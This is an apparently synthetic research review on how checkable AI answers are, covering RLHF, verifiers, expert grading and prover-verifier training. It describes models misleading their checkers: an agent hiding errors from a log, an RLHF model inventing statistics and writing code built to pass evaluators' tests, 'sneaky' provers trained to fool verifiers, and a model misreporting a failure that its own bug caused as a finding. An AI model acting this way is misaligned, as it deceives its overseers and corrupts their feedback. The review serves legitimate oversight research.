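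A test with 2026 models gives similar but weaker evidence. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) collected wrong programs that had passed a small set of tests but failed a much larger one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro then read programs without running them and judged whether they were correct. Each judge's score was how often it rated a correct program above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On programs from small models (about a billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79. On programs the two judges had written, the scores were between 0.59 and 0.64, whether a judge was reading its own programs or the other's.

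Zhang warns against attributing the drop to the generators' capability, because the two sets of programs differed in other ways. Most of the two stronger models' wrong programs could not be compared with a correct program for the same task, so the scores may partly reflect how well the judges recognized tasks with weak tests. The analysis was also exploratory and covered only two judges.

### Errors that are hard for one checker

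All these tests used models as checkers, and models have blind spots that people may not share. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged a fixed set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. A model may therefore miss an error because it would have made the same one, even if the error is obvious to someone else. This could explain part of the largest drop that Zhou and colleagues reported, since the verifier and the stronger generator both belonged to the Qwen family. It can't explain all of Pandit and colleagues' results, because GPT-5 also caught Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors less often than its own.

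Model checkers can also accept answers that would fool nobody. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to get an answer accepted. Qwen2.5-72B accepted such answers 66.8% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. How often these models miss errors is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would miss them, which only studies of human checkers can measure.

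The tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study were also unusual in having short answers that a program could compare with a key. An answer counted as correct if its final result was right, even if the reasoning was faulty. A verifier could often solve the problem and compare results, which labelers can't do when they judge an essay or a long summary.

Changing a checker's instructions can reveal errors it would otherwise miss. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that often accepted flawed olympiad proofs. Sometimes it repeated the faulty reasoning, and sometimes it filled a gap with its own argument and then approved the proof. The researchers used another model to search for better instructions and arrived at 12 sets. One set had the checker repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.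 The checker found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the sets, and in 108 with the strictest set alone.

The search had used those same 140 proofs, so the result is probably somewhat inflated. With the same instructions, a second model, Qwen3.5-35B, found errors in only 90 of them. Individual sets of instructions also led GPT-OSS-120B to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. Still, GPT-OSS-120B was able to find most of the errors it had missed.

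## What human checkers miss, and when experts still find flaws

Human checkers can miss flaws in a difficult answer because they have too little time, know too little about the subject, or don't see everything the answer depends on. These causes call for different remedies, and their importance varies with the kind of work. In late 2026, physicists could find almost no errors in the best model's calculations, while staff at a research organization judged that no leading model did any of their own tasks well enough.

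### Time, knowledge and access

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that can use tools and write programs, on 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, a quantity from research on how information escapes from black holes. A physicist would start from an earlier paper on a similar five-dimensional case, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. A physicist who co-wrote that paper needed about a day to do this. With only an hour, the same person might see that an answer was plausible but probably couldn't tell whether the number was right.

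Two of the five agents, running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, which Chandra and colleagues cite as an example of an error that would have been obvious to an expert. A physicist from another field could easily miss it, since the formulas are correct in their original setting. Extra time would help such a checker only if it was enough to learn the subject. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

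Even an expert with plenty of time can miss an error that lies outside the material under review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could generate, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only a write-up that didn't mention the limit would have had little reason to doubt the finding, but the settings and the empty outputs would have revealed the mistake.

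Labelers in the 2022 study had the whole passage and needed little special knowledge, so time and attention were probably their main constraints. People who judge code or research reports can lack time, expertise and the material they need to check an answer, all at once. This may help explain why people missed errors that OpenAI later found in some ChatGPT training data they had rated as flawless.

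### How often people accepted wrong answers in 2024

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested ordinary people as checkers in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). They are a different team from the one behind *Variation in Verification*. Models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and rearranged information into a requested form. Each type of task ranged from easy to hard.

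Participants then judged whether a model's answer was correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning the model declined or evaded the question. According to Nature's news report on the study, they classified wrong answers as correct roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and difficult questions. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded that people rely on models too much and that user supervision is not the solution.

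The researchers also found that earlier models often avoided questions, whereas larger models with more training on instructions and feedback more often gave plausible wrong answers. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out the same change. It matters for human checkers because an unanswered question is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

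Suppose an early model is asked 1,000 questions. It gets 400 right, avoids 400 and gets 200 wrong. A later model gets 600 right, avoids 50 and gets 350 wrong. If people accept every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, and object whenever a model avoids the question, the results are as follows.

| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 400 | 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 105 |
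| Total uncritiqueable | 460 | 705 |
| Miss rate on wrong answers | 30% | 30% |

People accept 45 more errors from the later model, even though it is more accurate and they are just as good at catching its wrong answers as before. The increase comes from questions that the model used to avoid and now attempts. People can therefore accept more errors even if the errors have not become subtler.

The 2024 figures are weak evidence of how often people would miss the errors of current models, because the models in the study are long out of date and the participants were not specialists. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from somewhat newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models still made mistakes on easy questions and attempted questions beyond them. But the examples were anecdotal, and the researchers did not test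 whether people noticed the errors.

### Physicians who could not improve a model's answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, included an experiment with experts. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote for judging a reply. A criterion might require the reply to mention a particular warning sign. A model scores replies against the criteria.

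In the experiment, some physicians wrote replies without AI, while others could consult and edit answers from OpenAI's September 2024 or April 2025 models. On average, physicians given the September 2024 answers improved on them, but those given the April 2025 answers did not.

The physicians may still have found flaws in the newer answers. A physician might add a missing question about other medicines but remove a useful explanation to keep the reply short, and the score could stay the same. Physicians may also have corrected things that the criteria didn't cover.

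The newer answers did have room for improvement. OpenAI's o3, one of the April 2025 models, scored 60% on HealthBench overall. The physicians who wrote the criteria had therefore described many qualities that o3's answers lacked, but the physicians who edited answers from these models did not add enough of those qualities to raise the average score. They presumably could have done so if they had seen the criteria, but they had to spot the omissions themselves.

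An experiment in which physicians criticized the answers would be closer to the 2022 study. It would include flaws that physicians noticed but could not fix, and flaws they could fix without affecting the score.

### Staff who graded work from their own jobs

Experts at Epoch AI found plenty to criticize in the work of much newer models. In October 2026 the organization tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

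Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the flaws were easy to see. When Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it received many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart was too cluttered to communicate well. One of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

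A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Graders who knew the work therefore found a difference that the index did not show. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

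The models did not reliably recognize these weaknesses. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Similarly, *Verification Mirage* found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. If Epoch had used the models as graders, their results would probably have looked better.

Epoch's standard was demanding, so mostly good work could fall short of it. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. The tests covered only a few tasks at one organization, so they don't show how often experts elsewhere would find fault.

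MIT researchers applied a lower standard to a much broader range of work, asking people with relevant job experience to grade models' output on tasks from many occupations. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, in preliminary results, models usually met a minimum standard but struggled to produce high-quality work without a person to refine it. A grader who asks only whether work is usable may accept output that an editor would send back.

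### Correct answers that experts marked wrong

Checkers can also criticize correct answers. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*, but the researchers initially thought it had made several more errors. When they looked closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of GPT-6 Astra's disputed answers proved right.

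Unclear questions can have the same effect. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so two physicists could have calculated correctly and reached different numbers. The researchers changed the grading to allow for the conventions the agents had used. They had already chosen to ask for numerical answers wherever possible, because a language model comparing formulas with the reference solutions might make mistakes.

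Mistaken objections make up a growing share of all objections as models improve. If f is the share of correct answers, a the share of these that a checker wrongly faults, and m the miss rate, the share of objections that are mistaken is

fa / [fa + (1 − f)(1 − m)]

Suppose a checker faults 4% of correct answers and catches every wrong one. The table shows the results for a weaker and a stronger model that each answer 1,000 questions.

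| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 980 |
| Correct answers that the checker faults | 20 | 39 |
| Wrong answers that the checker faults | 500 | 20 |
| Share of objections that are mistaken | 4% | 66% |

The checker is equally careful with both models. Nearly all of its objections to the weaker model's answers identify real errors, but about two-thirds of its objections to the stronger model's answers are mistaken. With this checker, even a model that never made an error would have an uncritiqueable share of at most 96%. A developer who used the objections in training would often penalize the stronger model for correct answers.

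*TheoPhysEval* treated a disagreement between a physicist and a model as a reason to examine both answers. This can't expose a mistake they share, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which could make shared mistakes more likely.

Other tests have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch considered three of the four benchmarks it had assessed flawed. Epoch's verdicts are weaker evidence of mistaken objections, because a benchmark can be flawed for reasons other than wrong answers in its key.

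### Why experts find flaws in some work but not in other work

One reason is that the number of flaws differs. GPT-6 Astra's calculations contained few wrong final answers, so the physicists had little to find. The same model scored only 65% on Epoch's tasks in October. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

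In physics, too, specialists who can no longer find errors in a model's calculations may still object to its choice of problem. Chandra and colleagues chose problems with definite answers, but they point out that a physicist must first decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations. They report that agents proposing new problems focus too much on details that people find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. These observations come from experience and conversations, and the researchers could not quantify them.

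It also matters who decides what counts as a flaw. The correct value of a physical quantity doesn't depend on what a physicist believes, so a model can be right when the physicist is wrong. But Epoch's staff are the natural authority on what a chart for their readers should do, so a more capable model could still disappoint them if it didn't know what they wanted. This doesn't explain all of Epoch's results, because setting a text limit too low and misreading the consequences are mistakes by anyone's standards.

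The experts also had different help. Epoch's graders had a list of requirements and knew from their own jobs what good work looked like. The physicians in HealthBench saw a conversation and a model's answer but not the criteria for a good reply. This may be why they did not improve the average score even though the answers fell short in many ways. But the two groups also judged different models, and Epoch's staff graded work while the physicians rewrote it. A direct test would ask physicians to find flaws and give only some of them the criteria.

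Hong and colleagues note that grading against a detailed standard takes more work than most benchmarks require. Most labelers could not spend as much time on each answer.

Experts still find flaws partly because the tests no longer include some tasks that models do well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

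## How training changes whether an answer can be checked

The 2022 rise in summaries that labelers couldn't fault appeared in models trained only to imitate labelers, so it can happen without training that rewards models for labelers' approval. Imitation may have contributed, because a model that copies labelers' writing more closely may also copy mistakes that labelers don't notice.

Most models that people use today have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues warned that if evaluators don't check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good but have systematic flaws. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding approval can make wrong answers more convincing, and rewarding only correct results can make answers hard for people to follow, although training against a weaker checker seems to keep them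 easier to follow.

### Rewarding what people can see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when people see only part of what a model did. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the person can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried and hid an error.

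Suppose the installation works half the time. A working program is worth 10 points and doing nothing is worth 0. A failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to repair. When the log is silent, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it did nothing. They therefore value a silent log at −0.6 points on average.

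| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value as it appears to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the program and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs the program and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF learns from the values in the last column, so it favors hiding errors even though showing them is better. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better even to a person who isn't gullible, unless they think a silent log has at least an 83% chance of concealing a failure.

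Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let V be the average real value of a model's behavior and A the average value it appears to have. Let O be the average amount by which the person overestimates the results, and U the average amount by which the person underestimates them. Then

A − V = O − U

If one model has the highest possible V, another has the highest possible A, and neither is best on both measures, then the second model has a higher A and a lower V than the first. Its A − V is therefore larger, so its O must be larger, its U smaller, or both.

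In the first outcome, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the model looks better partly because people overestimate it more. The definition concerns only the effect on people's beliefs, so the model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. In the second, which they call overjustification, the model does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent might produce a long log that nobody wants to read to prove that an installation succeeded. A written answer could have the same problem if it contained pages of detail that reassured the reader but added nothing.

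The proof assumes unlimited feedback and training that finds the behavior with the highest apparent value. It doesn't estimate how large the effect is in practice. It also covers only people who can't see everything, so it doesn't directly apply to labelers who have the whole answer but too little time to read it, although their position is similar.

Lang and colleagues tested their examples with a simulated person. In the installation example, the agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounted for what the simulated person could see, which produced the best behavior in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF produced it in none. This version requires knowing what a person would conclude from each possible log, which is hard to know about real people. In one of the installation cases, the agent trained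 this way still hid errors, because the person's feedback didn't contain enough information to rule that out.

### Testing people before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run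 it. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written each answer.

For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For APPS, they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people had usually relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgments.

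| Task and reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before | Share of all judgments that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it failed. The model's accuracy barely changed, but people approved its answers 6.0 to 14.3 points more often. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

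The labelers were just as careful with the trained model's answers. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up after training was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Before training, the model also sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the error, but after training it argued for the same answer throughout.

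The trained model's programs had more complicated structures, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and was clear enough for evaluators to spot a missing condition without running tests. The later one passed only 32.6% of the full set, but it passed all three tests the evaluators wrote.

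Wen and colleagues then trained the same starting models with a reward for correct answers, checked against the known answers or the full set of tests. On a random sample of 160 of the original 250 questions per task, accuracy rose, and the miss rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the larger increase came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

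### Doubts about the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and argued that the training had been unrealistic. Their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, a year after the original paper did.

Chandna and colleagues found two main problems with the QuALITY experiments. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not check the argument and could reward it for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened passages, and it rated 88.6% of those used for training and 86.4% of those used for validation as lacking enough information to answer the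 questions. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that it was guessing.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and instructed the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas under the original setup it had fallen slightly even as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model and instructions but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model failed to improve, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model, the instructions or both.

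Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups and showed that the model became more accurate. They did not repeat the human study, so they did not show whether people found the model's remaining wrong answers easier or harder to reject. A model that is right 70% of the time could still make mistakes that are more convincing than before.

Their criticism of the APPS experiment is milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on people.

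In a reply published with the reanalysis, Wen and colleagues said that they had deliberately used flawed rewards. They withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that shortening long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in earlier experiments who had no access to the passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

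The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened passages. Labelers do sometimes judge answers without reading the source, but a model that can't read the source can't win approval by being right, and developers would normally try to avoid that situation. The human results still describe how people judged these models, though it is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces models like them.

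Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings, which they distinguish from paid labelers' judgments. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update may be an example.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is further evidence that higher ratings can accompany more misleading answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements). These are faults of wording, and the comparison doesn't show how many wrong answers people accepted. But in the 2022 study, only answers with the top rating could count as uncritiqueable, so a similar change would have raised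 the uncritiqueable share without making the answers more honest.

### Training for correct answers alone

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers, rather than for approval, can also make its answers harder to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it when its final answer was correct.

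The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a confusing explanation did little to lower it.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds per solution. The contractors saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from several stages of training, so the model's rising accuracy could not make the task easier or harder. After the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, nearly 16,000 judgments remained. The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Their performance declined most on problems the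 model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The model's solutions here were hard to follow, but training had not rewarded it for persuading readers, so this problem differs from the one Wen and colleagues studied. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers on QuALITY, the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Under the rules of the 2022 study, such answers could still have counted as uncritiqueable.

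Rewarding correctness doesn't always have this effect. On APPS, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. One reason may be that the tests apply to the whole program, whereas the reward in the mathematics experiment depended only on the final number.

The result matters for current models because their training often includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their answers may still be intelligible, since other parts of their training, such as RLHF, can reward clear writing.

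### Training against a weaker verifier

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a way to keep solutions legible. They trained a large model, called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier that scored how likely a solution was to be correct. In one main run, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training as the prover. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from earlier rounds.
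2. The prover wrote solutions under one of two instructions. In its "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In its "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

In the next round, the verifier trained on these new solutions as well, so it learned to recognize the errors that had fooled it. In theory, the process ends with a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it, though real models only approximate this.

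Two of the sneaky solutions show how the errors changed. In an early one, the model had to work out how long a student spent on the last of three exams. It made three errors: it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later one, two people needed enough paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covered 400. The model calculated 3.25 gallons and rounded up to four, but the correct figure is 2.875, which rounds up to three. The rest of the solution follows sensibly from this one mistake, so a hurried reader could easily accept it.

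The helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check, since the training used no human judgments.

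People also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is close to how RLHF uses a reward model. They stopped each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The verifier generally became harder to fool over repeated rounds, but people in the pilot study did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. Training a model to convince a checker therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make its answers legible. With the helpful and sneaky roles, by contrast, the reward for being convincing depends on whether the answer is right.

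The method worked less well when the verifier was very small or as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check answers at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The experiments also used only one set of fairly easy problems, and the training required an answer key. Without one, researchers would have no direct way to decide which solutions should get the helpful reward and which should get the sneaky one. The method is therefore hard to use for summaries and essays.

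### The cost of legible answers

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracies at about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggested that it might occur because the model had to use the same written steps to find the answer and to justify it.

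Kim and Lee trained for correctness and checkability separately. They first trained a solver model to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution in a form that a smaller verifier could check, without changing the final answer. Training rewarded the translator for making correct solutions convincing and penalized it for making incorrect ones convincing. As in the earlier method, a sneaky version tried to fool the verifier with wrong answers.

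On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, and its solutions generally became shorter and better organized.

These results show that the tax can be avoided on this task, but Kim and Lee did not run a human study, so it is unclear whether people benefit. They also used small models that were old by 2026. They acknowledge that the ordinary method may have done badly because their version of it gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof.

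A translated solution may also differ from the way the solver reached its answer. This would matter to someone who wanted to understand the model's reasoning, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it.

Even a legible answer needs a careful checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory behind these methods assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. People skip steps and make mistakes, so they may check an answer poorly even if it passes in theory.

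### Subtle errors and convincing errors

Labelers can miss a larger share of a model's errors for two reasons. As a model improves, it can stop making obvious errors but keep making subtle ones that may have been there all along. Training for approval can also make a model's errors more convincing, so that people miss errors they would have caught before.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a checker accepts every correct answer. The table compares this model with two later versions, one that became more accurate and one that only became more convincing.

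| | Starting model | More accurate model | More convincing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 130 | 325 |
| Total uncritiqueable | 700 | 930 | 825 |
| Share of uncritiqueable answers that are wrong | 29% | 14% | 39% |

Both later versions have the same miss rate, and both have a higher uncritiqueable share than the starting model. But compared with an answer from the starting model that passes the check, one from the more accurate version deserves more trust, and one from the more convincing version deserves less.

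In practice, training can make a model more capable and also teach it to win approval for wrong answers. A developer can look for the second effect by testing the model before and after training on questions with known answers. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, greater accuracy can't explain the rise. If both rise, the developer can compare how often labelers miss the errors on questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. An increase would still be ambiguous, because a more capable model may make a subtler mistake on the same question. Training another copy of the starting model for correctness alone would help show how much of the increase comes from rewarding approval.

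The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. More time or expertise may help a checker find subtle errors. But if training rewards convincing errors, the model may learn to make errors that a better checker also misses. Changing the reward addresses the cause, provided the developer has some way to tell which answers are right.

Convincing errors may be difficult to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of a wrong answer in that activity. The probe distinguished good from bad programs almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model after RLHF.

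## Whether critique improves faster than generation

A more capable model's errors are harder for people to find, but the model may also be better at pointing them out. If this skill grows fast enough, the model's critiques could make up for what people miss. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues reported that larger models were generally better at criticizing their own answers "despite having harder-to-critique outputs", and that this ability "is improving more rapidly with scale" than the answers become harder to criticize. OpenAI put this more strongly in its summary of the work, describing "scale improving critique-writing more than summary-writing".

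The paper's version of the claim is about whether a model's critiques of its own answers become more useful as the model grows. OpenAI's version compares critique with summarization, which requires measuring both skills on one scale. The researchers tested both versions, and the evidence for the paper's version is much better.

### How often self-critiques were helpful

Labelers judged larger models' self-critiques to be helpful more often than those of smaller models.

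In a commentary on OpenAI's summary, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with the team, gave a randomly chosen example of a self-critique. A model summarized a text about the 1997 Singer Akai Cup by naming the host city and the three national teams, then criticized its answer for not mentioning the winners. Christiano considered this critique typical and could see how it would help a person, but didn't find it fully satisfying, partly because it was unclear how much detail a summary should include. A critic can ask for more detail in almost any short summary, so some of the improvement could come from larger models learning which details labelers want rather than noticing more errors.

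The researchers calculated the share of self-critiques that were helpful, first for all answers and then for only the "critiqueable" ones, in which labelers had found a flaw themselves. The distinction matters because the models had to name a flaw even in a perfect answer, and labelers found fewer flaws in larger models' answers. Suppose two models each write helpful critiques for half of their critiqueable answers and for none of the others. If 85% of the weaker model's answers are critiqueable, 42.5% of its self-critiques are helpful. If 70% of the stronger model's answers are critiqueable, only 35% of its self-critiques are helpful, although it is just as good a critic when there is something to criticize. In the study, the share rose with scale under both calculations, so the larger models improved enough to outweigh this effect.

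Counting only critiqueable answers leaves out answers whose flaws the labelers missed. Critiques of those answers would be the most valuable to a human judge.

The improvement also started from a low level. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than people's, though more often than those of InstructGPT-style models not trained on the task.

### Matching every critic with every writer

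When a larger model criticizes its own answers, both the critic and the answers differ from those of a smaller model. To separate the two effects, Saunders and colleagues had models of every size criticize critiqueable answers from models of every size. The numbers in the table are invented but follow the pattern they found. Each is the share of critiques that labelers consider helpful.

| | Small model's answers | Medium model's answers | Large model's answers |
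|---|---|---|---|
| Small critic | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| Medium critic | 44% | 38% | 32% |
| Large critic | 58% | 52% | 46% |

A larger critic does better on the same answers, gaining 14 points with each step up in size. Any given critic does worse on answers from larger models, losing 6 points with each step up in the writer's size. Both sizes increase together for self-critiques, which lie on the diagonal, so the share rises by 8 points per step, from 30% to 38% to 46%.

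Self-critiques become more helpful as models grow only if the critic's improvement outweighs the added difficulty of criticizing better answers. If each step up in size added 4 points through a better critic but took away 6 through better answers, self-critiques would become 2 points less helpful at each step. When Saunders and colleagues write that critique improves "more rapidly", they mean that the critic's improvement had the larger effect in their experiment.

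However, the 6 points don't measure how much better the summaries became, because the table covers only critiqueable answers. If a larger model wrote twice as many flawless summaries, but the flaws in its other summaries were as easy to describe as before, the table would not change. Another model might write summaries that were no better overall but had less noticeable flaws, and every critic would do worse on them. The diagonal could therefore rise whether summarization improved faster or slower than critique.

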